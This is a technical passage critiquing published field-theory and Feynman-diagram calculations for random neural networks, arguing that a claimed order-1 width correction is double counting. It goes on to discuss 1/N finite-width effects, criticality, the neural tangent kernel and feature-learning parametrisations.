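The first layer provides a clean test. Take φ(h) = h, a = 1 and no biases, so that ψ(h) = 2h and each neuron computes

h^i_1 = Σ_j W^{ij}_1 · 2x^j.

For a fixed input x this is exactly Gaussian at any width, with variance

(σ_w²/N) Σ_j (2x^j)² = 4σ_w²Δ_0,

where Δ_0 is the mean square of the input's components. No fluctuation from below can correct it, because there is no random layer below.

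In the recursion for X_1, only γ_2 = 4 is non-zero. The tree-level term is 4σ_w²Δ_0, and the k = 1 term is

(σ_w²/2) · (4/2) · 2Δ_0 · (1 + ½) = 3σ_w²Δ_0.

The recursion therefore gives 7σ_w²Δ_0, which is 75 per cent too large. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan also say that only petals without further cacti appear in the first layer. Keeping just the n = 0 term gives 6σ_w²Δ_0, which is still 50 per cent too large.

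Deeper layers are no better. In this linear network the true variance is multiplied by 4σ_w² at every layer and every width. Dividing the recursion by the true variance gives a simple rule for the ratio r_ℓ of the two:

r_ℓ = 3/2 + r_{ℓ−1}/4,  r_0 = 1.

The ratio rises from 1.75 in the first layer towards 2, so the "corrected" variance in a deep linear network is twice the true one for any σ_w.

### The missing linear term

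Jefferson and Ramakrishnan make the mistake when they replace M_ℓ with M_ℓ + m_ℓ. M_ℓ appears in two places in the exponent, so the replacement creates two new terms. They keep ½√(σ_w²/N) m_ℓ(z^i_ℓ)², which comes from the product with z², but their action omits M̃_ℓm_ℓ, which comes from the product M̃_ℓM_ℓ.

Without this term, the new field does not have mean zero. Integrating over M̃_ℓ sets M_ℓ equal to √(σ_w²/N) Σ_j ψ(h^j_{ℓ−1})², the same quantity as before, whose mean is m_ℓ. The shared variance of the neurons in layer ℓ is then

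a²σ_b² + √(σ_w²/N) m_ℓ + (σ_w²/N) Σ_j ψ(h^j_{ℓ−1})².

The weights' contribution appears twice, once as its mean and once as its actual value. Restoring the missing term makes M_ℓ equal to the actual value minus m_ℓ, so the two means cancel.

One can see the same cancellation in the diagrams. The term M̃_ℓm_ℓ is a vertex with a single leg, at which a stem can end without a loop. Physicists call a diagram that hangs from a line by a single stem a tadpole. For the line of a neuron in layer ℓ, the stem that ends at this vertex contributes

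2 · ½√(σ_w²/N) · (−1) · m_ℓ = −(σ_w²/N) ⟨Σ_j ψ(h^j_{ℓ−1})²⟩.

The factor of 2 comes from the two ways of joining the neuron's two external ends to the two z's. The stems that end in petals contribute the same amount with a plus sign, because the petals together make up the average of ψ². Every cactus cancels in this way, layer by layer from the first upwards.

The size of the mistake also follows from the definition of M_ℓ. Its mean is a sum of N terms divided by √N, so it grows as √N, while its deviations from the mean stay of order 1. The variance contains an extra factor √(σ_w²/N), so the mean contributes at order 1 and the deviations at order 1/√N. Omitting the linear term from the action counts the mean as a fluctuation, which produces an apparent fluctuation effect of order 1.

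### Two counting factors

If the linear term were the only problem, the diagrams in the linear example would double the variance of the first layer. The recursion gives a factor of 1.75 because it also miscounts the diagrams.

The first loop diagram should have a factor of 2 for the two ways of attaching the external ends, which cancels the ½ in the vertex. Grosvenor and Jefferson include this factor in their 2021 calculation, but the value γ_2a²σ_w²Δ_{ℓ−1}/2 omits it. The value also should not contain a², which comes from replacing integrals over depth by a times a sum over layers, although the sums in the lattice action have no factor of a. The recursion then adds a loop with the bare propagator to half a loop with the corrected one, even though the corrected propagator already includes the bare one.

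The table gives the variance in the linear example relative to its true value.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published recursion | 1.75 | 1.94 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| Action without the linear term, solved exactly | 2 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Action with the linear term | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, each layer adds its own excess to that of the layer below, so the error grows with depth. The counting in the published recursion hides most of this growth.

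Another incorrect counting factor undermines the proof of convergence. By Wick's theorem, a vertex with four h's can form two petals in three ways, so ⟨h⁴⟩ = 3Δ². Jefferson and Ramakrishnan divide by 3 when they should multiply by it, and likewise by 15 for three petals. Their tree-level recursion correctly multiplies by the same numbers.

With multiplication, the ratio of each term in the sum over petals to the one before is roughly (2k + 1) · 4Δ/π². For any variance, this ratio exceeds 1 once k is large enough, so the sum diverges, like the expanded tree-level series discussed earlier. At Δ = 0.57, the settled variance of the standard critical tanh network, the ratio exceeds 1 from about k = 2. The proof is correct for the printed series, but that series is not the sum of the diagrams.

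### The same sum in the 2021 theory

Grosvenor and Jefferson noticed the linear term and write that they absorb these tadpoles by shifting the source of the partner field. A calculation ends by setting every source to zero. After the shift, however, setting the original source to zero gives the new one a particular non-zero value, which restores the absorbed term. Their Feynman rules omit this term, so in effect they set the new source to zero and lose it.

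The linear version of their recurrent network, with decay rate γ and noise strength κ, shows the consequence in closed form. The propagator is simplest as a function of frequency ω. If one leaves the mean of the auxiliary field out of the free part, the contribution of the noise is κ/(ω² + γ²). Each loop of a cactus multiplies this by σ_w²/(ω² + γ²), and for σ_w² < γ² the geometric series adds up to

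κ/(ω² + γ²) · [1 + σ_w²/(ω² + γ²) + …] = κ/(ω² + γ² − σ_w²).

This is exactly the result that Grosvenor and Jefferson call the tree-level propagator. Their free part already contains the mean, so all the cacti are in it. They then multiply it by the same series again and obtain

κ(ω² + γ²)/(ω² + γ² − σ_w²)².

A calculation without any diagrams shows which of the two is right. Switch off the noise and keep a fixed random bias b. The linear network settles where γh = Wh + b, so

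h = b/γ + Wb/γ² + W²b/γ³ + …

At infinite width, each multiplication by W multiplies the mean square of a vector by σ_w², and the different terms of the series are uncorrelated. Adding their mean squares gives

σ_b²/γ² · [1 + σ_w²/γ² + (σ_w²/γ²)² + …] = σ_b²/(γ² − σ_w²).

This is the tree-level answer. With γ = 1, it is 2σ_b² at σ_w² = 0.5 and 10σ_b² at σ_w² = 0.9, while the formula with the order-1 correction gives 4σ_b² and 100σ_b².

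In the series, a cactus that is a tower of n loops represents the part of the signal that has passed through the weights n times. In a feedforward network, this part entered n layers earlier. All cacti vanish at σ_w = 0 because every weight is then zero and no signal passes through the weights, so their vanishing there is not evidence that they describe fluctuations between networks.

The argument extends to the cubic term of tanh, which Grosvenor and Jefferson also include. Petals then replace σ_w² with σ_w²(1 − 2Y), where Y is the full propagator at zero time difference. If we start from the propagator without the mean, the sum of all cacti satisfies the same self-consistent equation as their tree-level result, with Y in place of G(0).

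At γ = 1 and σ_w² = 0.9, the order-1 correction raises the correlation length from 3.2 to 17.4. Grosvenor and Jefferson hoped that this correction might account for the gap between measured correlation lengths and those predicted from the central limit theorem, but it can't, because it comes from double counting.

It also explains why the correction did not move the critical point, which had surprised them. A geometric series diverges at the same value of σ_w² whether one includes it once or twice.

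### The central limit theorem and mean-field theory

Grosvenor and Jefferson wrote that it was unclear whether results from the central limit theorem already included the correction. They still concluded that mean-field theory and the central limit theorem generally disagree for random networks, even at infinite width. They supported this with the Ising model of a magnet, for which mean-field theory gives wrong results in low dimensions.

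The linear calculation answers their question by showing that the infinite-width result and mean-field theory both contain the cacti once. The comparison with the Ising model fails because a spin in a low-dimensional magnet interacts with only a few neighbours, whose fluctuations do not average out. A neuron instead receives input from all N neurons of the layer below, and the relative fluctuation of their mean square shrinks as 1/√N. A closer analogue is a magnet in which every spin interacts weakly with every other, where mean-field theory becomes exact for large systems.

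Other derivations find no correction between the mean-field result and order 1/N. Segadlo and colleagues obtain the mean-field equation as the leading term of their expansion and a correction proportional to 1/N as the next term. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) uses a similar pair of auxiliary fields and explains that no linear term remains because the expansion starts from a stationary point of the action, where first derivatives vanish. The first correction then comes from the second derivatives.

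*Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2022) also finds that the variance at finite width differs from its infinite-width value by order 1/N, for a class of activation functions that includes tanh. *Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) finds that the variance of a network's output across random initializations also scales as 1/N at large N. In a nonlinear network, these differences between networks shift the average variance of later layers, but only by order 1/N.

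Existing simulations are accurate enough to rule out the larger effect in ordinary networks. In the ReLU networks that Segadlo and colleagues simulated (σ_w² = 1.6, σ_b² = 0.2), the variance settled at 1, as mean-field theory predicts. The weights in these networks pass on 0.8 times the variance of the layer below. The action without the linear term counts this contribution twice, which would make the variance settle at 5.

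The correction has attracted little public scrutiny. Grosvenor and Jefferson's response to Erbin answers 33 numbered points, and Erbin does not question the correction in any of them. The abstract of a later talk by Jefferson (2025), *NN/QFT correspondence*, mentions only finite-width effects, controlled by the ratio of depth to width, and identifies the Gaussian process limit with a free field theory. The 2026 paper then presented the order-1 claim again as one of its main results.

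Jefferson and Ramakrishnan list their companion paper with Abbas Abbasli as work in progress. A very small experiment would be enough to test the order-1 correction. In a single random linear layer of 1,000 neurons, the mean square is typically within 4.5 per cent of the exact variance, while the recursion predicts an excess of 75 per cent.

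## What does the 1/N expansion say about networks of finite width?

At infinite width, every network in the ensemble has the same mean square in each layer. Real networks have a few hundred or a few thousand neurons per layer, so the mean square differs between networks drawn from the same distribution, and the differences can build up with depth. This is easiest to see in a network without activation functions, because we can calculate its statistics exactly at every width.

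### A deep linear network

Take φ(h) = h and no biases. With layer ℓ − 1 fixed, the neurons of layer ℓ are N independent Gaussians with variance σ_w²q_{ℓ−1}, where q_{ℓ−1} is the mean square measured in this one network. So

q_ℓ = σ_w² q_{ℓ−1} · (1/N) Σ_i Z_i²,

with independent standard normal variables Z_i. The last factor is a chi-squared variable with N degrees of freedom, divided by N. It has mean 1 and mean square 1 + 2/N, and it does not depend on anything that happened in the lower layers. The mean square of layer L is therefore σ_w^{2L}q_0 times a product of L independent factors, which gives

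⟨q_L⟩ = σ_w^{2L} q_0,  ⟨q_L²⟩/⟨q_L⟩² = (1 + 2/N)^L.

The average does not depend on the width at all, but the spread does. For 50 layers with σ_w = 1 and q_0 = 1:

| | N = 100 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of q_50 | 1 | 1 |
| Second moment over squared mean | 2.69 | 1.105 |
| Median of q_50 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Range that holds nine networks in ten | 0.12 to 3.1 | 0.57 to 1.6 |

The median is below the average because the factors multiply. The logarithm of each factor has a mean of about −1/N and a variance of about 2/N, so the logarithm of q_L is roughly Gaussian with mean −L/N and variance 2L/N. A few networks with very large signals keep the average at 1 while most networks fall below it.

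For large N the ratio (1 + 2/N)^L is close to e^{2L/N}, so it depends mainly on L/N. A network of 500 layers with 1,000 neurons each has a ratio of 2.72, almost the same as 50 layers of 100. This dependence on L/N also limits what the Gaussian process theorems cover. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proves convergence to a Gaussian process for a fixed depth as the widths go to infinity. If the depth of this linear network instead grows in proportion to its width, the spread remains however wide the network is.

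### How the fourth cumulant grows with depth

With an activation function, the neurons of layer ℓ still share one variance, V_ℓ = σ_b² + (σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ(h^j_{ℓ−1})², which differs from network to network. If F_ℓ/N is the variance of V_ℓ over the ensemble, then, as before, the squares of two neurons in layer ℓ have covariance F_ℓ/N, and each neuron has fourth cumulant 3F_ℓ/N.

V_{ℓ+1} varies for two reasons. Even if V_ℓ were the same in every network, V_{ℓ+1} would contain a mean over N random neurons, whose sampling noise has variance (σ_w⁴/N)(⟨φ⁴⟩ − ⟨φ²⟩²). In addition, V_ℓ differs from its average by some amount δ, and this shifts V_{ℓ+1} by χ_vδ on average. Here χ_v = σ_w² d⟨φ²⟩/dΔ is the slope of the recursion for the layer variance. The two contributions to the variance add, so to leading order in 1/N

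F_{ℓ+1} = σ_w⁴(⟨φ⁴⟩ − ⟨φ²⟩²) + χ_v² F_ℓ,  F_1 = 0.

The starting value is zero because the first layer is exactly Gaussian for a fixed input. Only the noise term contributes in the second layer, and 3F_2/N is the fourth cumulant found earlier for a network with one hidden layer.

Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, derived this recursion for any number of inputs, with F now depending on four of them. Working up one layer at a time, the method averages over the weights to get from one layer's activations to the next layer's pre-activations, then averages over those pre-activations. It keeps only the first correction in 1/N at each step. Yaida compares this to the renormalisation group, where layers correspond to scales and F to a coupling that changes with scale. According to Hanin, this was the first systematic calculation for arbitrary depth, width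 and activation function. Earlier calculations had covered only special quantities in linear and ReLU networks. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* later built on the same method.

The result can also be written as an action. For a few neurons of layer ℓ and one input it is

S = Σ_i (h^i)²/(2Δ_ℓ) − (F_ℓ/(8NΔ_ℓ⁴)) (Σ_i (h^i)²)² + …,

apart from a correction of order 1/N to the first coefficient. Squaring the sum produces terms (h^i)²(h^j)², which couple different neurons of the same layer.

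The slope χ_v determines whether the fluctuations accumulate. The table gives the variance of V_ℓ relative to Δ_ℓ², to leading order, for four kinds of network.

| Network | Relative variance of V_ℓ | At layer 50, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, no biases | 2(ℓ − 1)/N | 0.098 |
| ReLU, no biases | 5(ℓ − 1)/N | 0.245 |
| tanh, σ_w² = 1, no biases | about 2ℓ/(3N) | 0.03 |
| tanh, σ_w² = 1.76, σ_b² = 0.05 | levels off at 0.93/N | 0.0009 |

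A ReLU network passes on every relative change in V_ℓ in full, so its layers contribute equally, and the exact result is (1 + 5/N)^{ℓ−1} − 1. The third network is also critical, but its variance shrinks slowly with depth, as 1/(2ℓ), which removes part of the accumulated fluctuations. In the fourth network χ_v is 0.52, so noise from more than a few layers back has little effect.

The common statement that the depth-to-width ratio L/N controls finite-width effects holds for the size of the signal only when nothing pulls that size back to a fixed value. In the standard critical tanh network, something does pull it back, and the size fluctuates no more in a 50-layer network than in a 10-layer one.

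Comparisons between inputs are different. At the edge of chaos, each layer multiplies the small squared distance between two responses by a random factor,

(σ_w²/N) Σ_j φ′(h^j)² Z_j²,

with mean χ₁ = 1 and variance (3⟨φ′⁴⟩/⟨φ′²⟩² − 1)/N. Numerical integration for the fourth network gives 3.0/N, compared with 2/N in a linear network. Nothing restores this distance while it is small, so its fluctuations do accumulate in proportion to L/N, although those of the signal's size do not.

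### Measurements of the fourth cumulant

Sundberg and Furnstahl (2025), in *Criticality analysis of nuclear binding energy neural networks*, tested the recursion on small networks that take the numbers of protons and neutrons in a nucleus as input. They drew 500,000 random networks with two hidden layers at each of several widths and fed them the values for iron-56. The distribution of outputs looked Gaussian at widths of about 120 and above. At width 120, it was Gaussian for networks with one hidden layer but clearly not for those with eight.

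The exact ReLU formula agrees with this. At width 120, the fourth cumulant of the output, divided by the squared variance, is 0.13 for one hidden layer, 0.26 for two and 1.16 for eight.

At width 240 they measured the fourth cumulant at different depths. For ReLU with σ_w² = 2 and no biases it grew linearly, as predicted. For σ_w² = 3 it grew exponentially and for σ_w² = 1 it shrank exponentially, and Sundberg and Furnstahl conclude that only critical networks have a controlled expansion in depth over width. But they did not divide the cumulant by the squared variance, which itself grows or shrinks exponentially away from σ_w² = 2. After this division the ReLU result is 15(ℓ − 1)/N for every σ_w², so the shape of the distribution changes at the same rate in all three cases. (Their formula for a single input has χ_v where the recursion has χ_v². At σ_w² = 2 this makes no difference, because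 χ_v is 1.)

In a further test with Softplus, a smoothed version of ReLU, the fourth cumulant levelled off with depth at σ_w² = 1. The recursion gives this result whenever χ_v stays below 1.

### The average variance at finite width

Fluctuations in V also shift the average variance of later layers, if the activation function is nonlinear. Write g(Δ) for the average of φ(h)² over a Gaussian h of variance Δ, and S_ℓ/N for the difference between the average variance and its infinite-width value. Expanding g around Δ_ℓ to second order gives

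S_{ℓ+1} = χ_v S_ℓ + ½σ_w² g″(Δ_ℓ) F_ℓ,

which is Yaida's third recursion for a single input. In the diagrams of Jefferson and Ramakrishnan, two stems that join at a common loop produce this term.

For linear and ReLU networks without biases, g is a straight line, so g″ is zero and the average variance does not depend on width. For tanh, g bends downwards, so the average falls slightly. At σ_w² = 1.76 and σ_b² = 0.05, S settles at about −0.22, which lowers the layer variance of 0.57 by 0.4 per cent at N = 100 and 0.05 per cent at N = 784. This is the real effect of differences between networks on the average variance, and unlike the order-1 correction, it disappears at infinite width.

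### Correlations between layers

Jefferson and Ramakrishnan also use their diagrams to study how strongly different layers depend on each other. Only the layer variances appear at order 1. Correlations between two layers first appear at order 1/N, and correlations among three layers at order 1/N². The distance between two layers does not change the order of their correlation, because each further step along the chain adds a stem with a factor of 1/N and a loop with a factor of N, which cancel.

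The linear network provides an exact test. Take one neuron in each of layers k < ℓ < m and divide its square by its average. For layers ℓ and m, the average product of these two numbers exceeds 1 by

(1 + 2/N)^ℓ − 1 ≈ 2ℓ/N.

Only the shallower layer appears in this formula. Every layer above ℓ inherits the mean square q_ℓ, and the random factors added later average to 1. For all three layers the cumulant is

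(1 + 2/N)^ℓ [(1 + 4/N)^k − 1] − 2[(1 + 2/N)^k − 1] ≈ [4k(k − 1) + 8kℓ]/N².

The terms of order 1/N cancel, which confirms the hierarchy. For layers 10, 20 and 30 the exact values are:

| | N = 1,000 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 10 and 20 | 0.020 | 0.22 |
| Layers 20 and 30 | 0.041 | 0.49 |
| All three layers (cumulant) | 0.002 | 0.28 |

The hierarchy applies only to the cumulant. The average of the product of the three squares also includes the correlations between each pair, so it exceeds 1 at order 1/N, by 0.083 at N = 1,000.

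The last column shows that counting powers of 1/N can misjudge the relative size of terms. At N = 100, the three-layer cumulant is larger than the correlation between layers 10 and 20, although it is formally of higher order in 1/N. Each power of 1/N comes with a power of the depth ℓ, so higher-order terms are reliably smaller only when ℓ/N is small.

In a network with a settled variance, the correlation between two layers depends on the distance between them more than the diagrams show. It is still of order 1/N, but each layer in between multiplies it by χ_v. In the standard critical tanh network, the correlation roughly halves with each layer, so layers 10 and 20 are nearly independent.

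### The mushroom diagrams of 2021

The theory of Grosvenor and Jefferson has an expansion parameter of the same kind, γT/N, where γT is the dimensionless depth. Their corrections of this order come from what they call mushroom diagrams. A mushroom is a cactus diagram with exactly one cap, which is a closed loop not tied to any particular time. Integrating over the cap's position in time gives a factor of T, and the 1/N from the vertices remains because no free sum over neurons cancels it. When the cubic term of tanh is included, the cap can sit on any loop of a branching cactus, and there are also diagrams in which extra lines join two vertices on the same loop.

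Grosvenor and Jefferson sum all of these into an explicit formula for the propagator and derive a corrected correlation length from it. One cap gives a contribution of order T²/N through the constant part of the propagator, which is why they require small biases. They also point out that γT/N does not account for all the corrections, since terms of order T^m/N^n occur for every m up to n. With T around 10 and N around 100, a term of order T/N² is as large as one of order T³/N³.

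The factor of T is doubtful, however. In their rules, the cap contains a neuron's response to a disturbance of itself at the same instant, which they set to one half. But this response is zero in a layered network, because each layer receives input only from the layer beneath it. It is also zero in a recurrent network if each small time step uses only the previous state. In both cases the cap vanishes.

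The series for the settled state of a linear recurrent network, h = b/γ + Wb/γ² + W²b/γ³ + …, again allows a check. The average of W² is σ_w²/N times the identity matrix, because only the diagonal weights contribute. To first order in σ_w², the mean square of a neuron is therefore

(σ_b²/γ²) [1 + (σ_w²/γ²)(1 + 2/N)].

There is a correction of order 1/N, but it does not contain T. This is expected, because below the transition the effect of the network's distant past dies out, and the network's state at one time cannot depend on how much longer it will run. The published mushroom terms therefore appear to come from the choice of one half, not from finite width.

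Finite-width corrections grow with the ratio of depth to width when those from earlier layers persist through the network, as in the linear and ReLU examples. This growth is absent at weak coupling with biases, the regime where the 2021 theory applies. In a linear layered network with σ_w² = 0.9 and biases, the relative variance of V levels off at 8.5/N as depth increases.

### Where the expansion fails

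Depth is the most familiar limit on the 1/N expansion. The table compares the exact second moment in the linear network at N = 100 with its 1/N expansion at fixed depth.

| Depth L | Exact | First-order | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.104 | 1.100 | 1.104 |
| 50 | 2.69 | 2.00 | 2.49 |
| 200 | 52 | 5.0 | 13 |

Sundberg and Furnstahl, following the textbook, distinguish three regimes: Gaussian when L/N is close to zero, "effectively deep" when it is small but not negligible, and beyond any effective description when it reaches 1. For the linear network, however, the series converges for every L/N, though larger values require more terms. But at L/N = 2 the second moment poorly describes a typical network. The median of q_200 is about e^{−2}, or 0.14, while rare networks with very large signals raise the second moment to 52.

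The 1/N expansion can fail for rare events even in wide networks. The k-th moment of q_L, divided by the k-th power of its mean, is roughly e^{k(k−1)L/N}, so the effective expansion parameter grows as k². With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the second moment is only 2 per cent above its infinite-width value, but the tenth is 2.4 times its infinite-width value. A Gaussian with a few correction terms can describe the bulk of the distribution but be badly wrong in its tails.

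Grosvenor and Jefferson raise the same concern. They cite exact results by Jacob Zavatone-Veth and Cengiz Pehlevan for linear and ReLU networks without biases. The outputs of these networks have heavy tails, visible even at a width of 100. A change in the variance cannot explain these tails, because the exact curves cross the Gaussian in two places.

The role of strong coupling is less clear. Jefferson and Ramakrishnan suspect, based on a few sample diagrams of order 1/N, that the expansion breaks down at large σ_w², and that the breakdown might be connected with the chaotic phase. For a single input, the plain tanh network shows no sign of this. With σ_b² = 0.05, the relative variance of V settles at 1.0/N for σ_w² = 1, 0.93/N for σ_w² = 1.76 and 0.57/N for σ_w² = 3. It falls because large σ_w² saturates the neurons, and saturated neurons all have squared activations close to 1.

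For the distance between two nearby inputs, by contrast, the variance of the random factor relative to its squared mean rises from 3.0/N per layer at σ_w² = 1.76 to 4.4/N at σ_w² = 3. In the modified network that Jefferson and Ramakrishnan's equation describes, fluctuations accumulate even for a single input when σ_w² is large. The signals grow until the activation function is effectively linear, and the fluctuations then accumulate by about 2/N per layer.

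The expansion also assumes that the infinite-width limit is Gaussian. *Random ReLU Neural Networks as Non-Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows that some wide shallow networks converge to non-Gaussian processes, depending on the distribution of their weights, so a Gaussian is the wrong starting point for those networks at any width.

### Does finite width move the critical point?

Grosvenor and Jefferson originally hoped to find out whether finite width shifts the edge of chaos. But at σ_b² = 0.05 and width 784, their corrections did not explain the gap between the predicted value of 1.76 and the reported value of 1.55.

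The value 1.55 comes from a plot in *Towards quantifying information flows* (Erdmenger, Grosvenor and Jefferson, 2021). They trained tanh networks of many depths and weight variances on MNIST for 15 epochs and mapped the accuracy. Deeper networks trained best near the transition, and accuracy fell off on both sides. In the caption, they give only the theoretical value of 1.76 and call the plot a "sanity check", limited by the computing time on Google's free Colab service. So 1.55 seems to be a reading of where the trainable region extends to the greatest depth, not a measurement of a diverging correlation length.

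Such a map cannot locate the transition precisely. At σ_w² = 1.55, the infinite-width theory gives χ₁ = 0.951 and a correlation length of 20 layers. As a rule of thumb, networks train up to a depth of about six correlation lengths, so this one should train up to about 120 layers. The map would need many networks deeper than that to distinguish 1.55 from 1.76. Accuracy after only 15 epochs also depends on how fast a network learns, and learning speed can favour a σ_w² other than the critical value.

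The size of the gap is another reason for doubt. If 1.55 were the critical point at N = 784, finite width would have to raise χ₁ there by 0.049, so c in a correction of the form c/N would have to be about 38. The coefficients calculated above for tanh networks lie between 0.2 and 5. Corrections of that size would move the transition by roughly 0.01, which is too little to see on a plot of accuracy.

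Bukva and colleagues found a depth limit of about 270 layers at 1.76, which also fits this value better. If the true transition were at 1.55, a network at 1.76 would be well inside the chaotic phase, and the same rule would give a limit of roughly 130 layers.

The 2021 calculation could not have revealed a shift, because its expansion fails at the transition. The only new divergence that Grosvenor and Jefferson find lies beyond the transition, where their formula no longer applies.

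There is also a general reason, which would hold even if all their diagrams were right. Suppose that the true propagator diverges at x = ε instead of x = 0, where x is the distance from the infinite-width transition and ε is of order 1/N. Expanding in ε gives

1/(x − ε) = 1/x + ε/x² + ε²/x³ + …

Every term diverges at x = 0, so a calculation to any finite order leaves the transition there, and the shift appears only as a stronger divergence. Finding the shifted position requires summing the whole series or calculating the position of the divergence directly, for example from the average growth rate of the logarithm of the distance between two inputs.

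## What do these descriptions explain about trained networks?

The calculations for random networks rely on the weights into a layer being independent of the signal that arrives there. Training removes this independence because it adjusts every weight in response to the data. *TASI Lectures on Physics for Machine Learning* (Halverson, 2024) describes training as a change in the distribution of the parameters, so averages such as ⟨f(x)f(x′)⟩ depend on the training time t. Once training starts, that distribution is no longer a product of independent Gaussians.

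A very small network shows how this happens. It has one hidden layer of N linear neurons, one input x = 1 and one target y:

f = (1/√N) Σ_j w_j u_j.

Here u_j is the weight into neuron j and w_j the weight out of it, and all of them start as independent Gaussians with variance 1. Training reduces the loss ½(f − y)² by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

du_j/dt = −(f − y) w_j/√N,  dw_j/dt = −(f − y) u_j/√N.

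When training ends, f = y, so the mean of w_ju_j over the neurons is y/√N. For y = 1 and N = 1,000, the correlation between a neuron's two weights is only 0.03, but across a thousand neurons these correlations add up to the entire output. If the weights were independent, the output would average zero.

### The neural tangent kernel

The change in the output follows from the chain rule. In any network, the loss L depends on the parameters θ_μ only through the outputs at the training inputs x_α. Under gradient flow, dθ_μ/dt = −∂L/∂θ_μ, so

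df(x)/dt = −Σ_α Θ(x,x_α) ∂L/∂f(x_α),

Θ(x,x′) = Σ_μ (∂f(x)/∂θ_μ)(∂f(x′)/∂θ_μ).

Θ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). It is large when the parameters that affect the output at x also affect the output at x′, so that correcting one output shifts the other. This equation is exact at every width, but Θ generally changes with the parameters.

In the small network, Θ is the mean of u_j² + w_j² over the neurons, which starts close to 2. Differentiating it gives

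dΘ/dt = −4f(f − y)/N,  df/dt = −Θ(f − y),

so Θ² − 4f²/N stays constant during training. If f starts at 0 and Θ at 2, the final kernel is 2√(1 + y²/N). For y = 1 it rises by 0.5 per cent at N = 100 and by 0.05 per cent at N = 1,000. At infinite width it does not change at all.

The same happens in deep networks. If a hidden weight is written as w/√N, the gradient with respect to w contains one factor of 1/√N from this prefactor and another because a single neuron's influence on the output is about 1/√N. Training therefore moves w by about 1/N and the full weight by about N^{−3/2}. These changes line up with the activations that caused them, so the effects of N such changes on the next neuron add up instead of cancelling, but their sum is still only about 1/√N. At infinite width, the hidden pre-activations therefore keep their initial values, and Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018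 that the NTK does too.

With a fixed kernel and a squared loss, one can solve the training equation. For a single training example x₁ with target y, the result is

f_∞(x) = f_0(x) + [Θ(x,x₁)/Θ(x₁,x₁)] (y − f_0(x₁)),

where f_0 is the untrained network. With more examples, the ratio becomes a product of matrices. Averaging over the ensemble removes f_0 and leaves kernel regression, a standard method that predicts from similarities between inputs. Since f_∞ is a linear function of the Gaussian f_0, it is Gaussian too. In this limit, training turns one free field theory into another, with a new mean and covariance.

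This makes the limit easy to analyse. Simon, Kunin and colleagues report in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that the limit accurately predicts test error for networks in this regime. But it leaves out feature learning, the change in a network's internal representations, so it often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

In the small network, half of Θ comes from the hidden weights u_j, so they account for half of the learning, even though each moves by only about 1/√N and the hidden neurons' responses stay fixed. This suggests a different description from the one in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, according to which only the last layer's weights change noticeably in this limit.

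### Feature learning at infinite width

The result depends on how one takes the limit. Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, divide the output by a number γ and multiply the learning rate by γ². Because the output is smaller, the weights must move further to reach the target. They let the width N and γ grow together, with γ₀ = γ/√N fixed. This in effect replaces the standard factor of 1/√N in the last layer with 1/N, so an infinitely wide network starts with an output of zero.

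In the small network, the conserved quantity becomes Θ² − 4γ₀²f², where Θ now includes the factor γ². The final kernel is

Θ = 2√(1 + γ₀²y²),

and the width has disappeared from the formula. The table gives the results for y = 1. Its first column corresponds to the standard scaling at N = 1,000.

| γ₀ | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final kernel (2 before training) | 2.001 | 2.01 | 2.83 | 6.32 |
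| First-order approximation, 2 + γ₀² | 2.001 | 2.01 | 3.00 | 11.00 |
| Correlation between u_j and w_j | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Theorists call training with small γ₀ "lazy" and training with large γ₀ "rich". If each neuron is a point with coordinates u_j and w_j, the points form a round cloud before training. The cloud stays round in the lazy limit. At γ₀ = 1, training stretches it along the diagonal u = w, from a standard deviation of 1 to 1.55, and narrows it to 0.64 in the perpendicular direction.

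Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues that shows the same contrast at finite width. A network of 200 ReLU neurons learned to imitate a "teacher" network of three neurons with two-dimensional inputs. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. When it was multiplied by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved.

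Versions of this scaling appeared around 2018 for networks with one hidden layer, called "mean-field" networks. Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended it to any depth in 2021 as the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP. In a hidden layer under μP, each weight starts at a random size of about 1/√N, and training changes it by about 1/N. For N = 1,000, these are about 0.032 and 0.001. The changes are small but aligned with the signal, so they can still shift a neuron's pre-activation by an amount of order 1.

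The learning rate in the small network shows why hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, carry over from narrow networks to wide ones under μP. Near the end of training, each step with learning rate η multiplies the error by 1 − ηΘ, so training is stable only if η is below 2/Θ. At γ₀ = y = 1, this limit is 0.71 at every width.

Many programs instead store w_j/√N directly as the trainable weight. This leaves the distribution of the network's outputs before training unchanged, but its kernel becomes about N + 1. The largest stable learning rate is then 0.02 at N = 100 and 0.0002 at N = 10,000, so a rate tuned on the narrow network would make the wide one diverge. Later work extended μP from width to depth.

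### Diagrams for the kernel at finite width

Another way to recover feature learning is to keep the standard scaling and calculate corrections in 1/N. Ethan Dyer and Guy Gur-Ari (2019) used Feynman diagrams to find the power of 1/N with which each correlation function of the NTK scales. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, give rules for calculating the values of these functions as well.

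In the paper's diagrams, solid lines represent pre-activations and dotted lines represent the deviation of the NTK from its average. To compute a quantity at the next layer, one draws every allowed diagram with the right external lines and adds up the corresponding formulas. At order 1/N, describing the statistics of a random network requires the fourth cumulant of the pre-activations, four similar functions that involve the NTK, and corrections to the averages of the two kernels. Describing training to the same order also requires higher derivatives of the output, because they determine how the NTK changes. The paper gives rules for these derivatives too.

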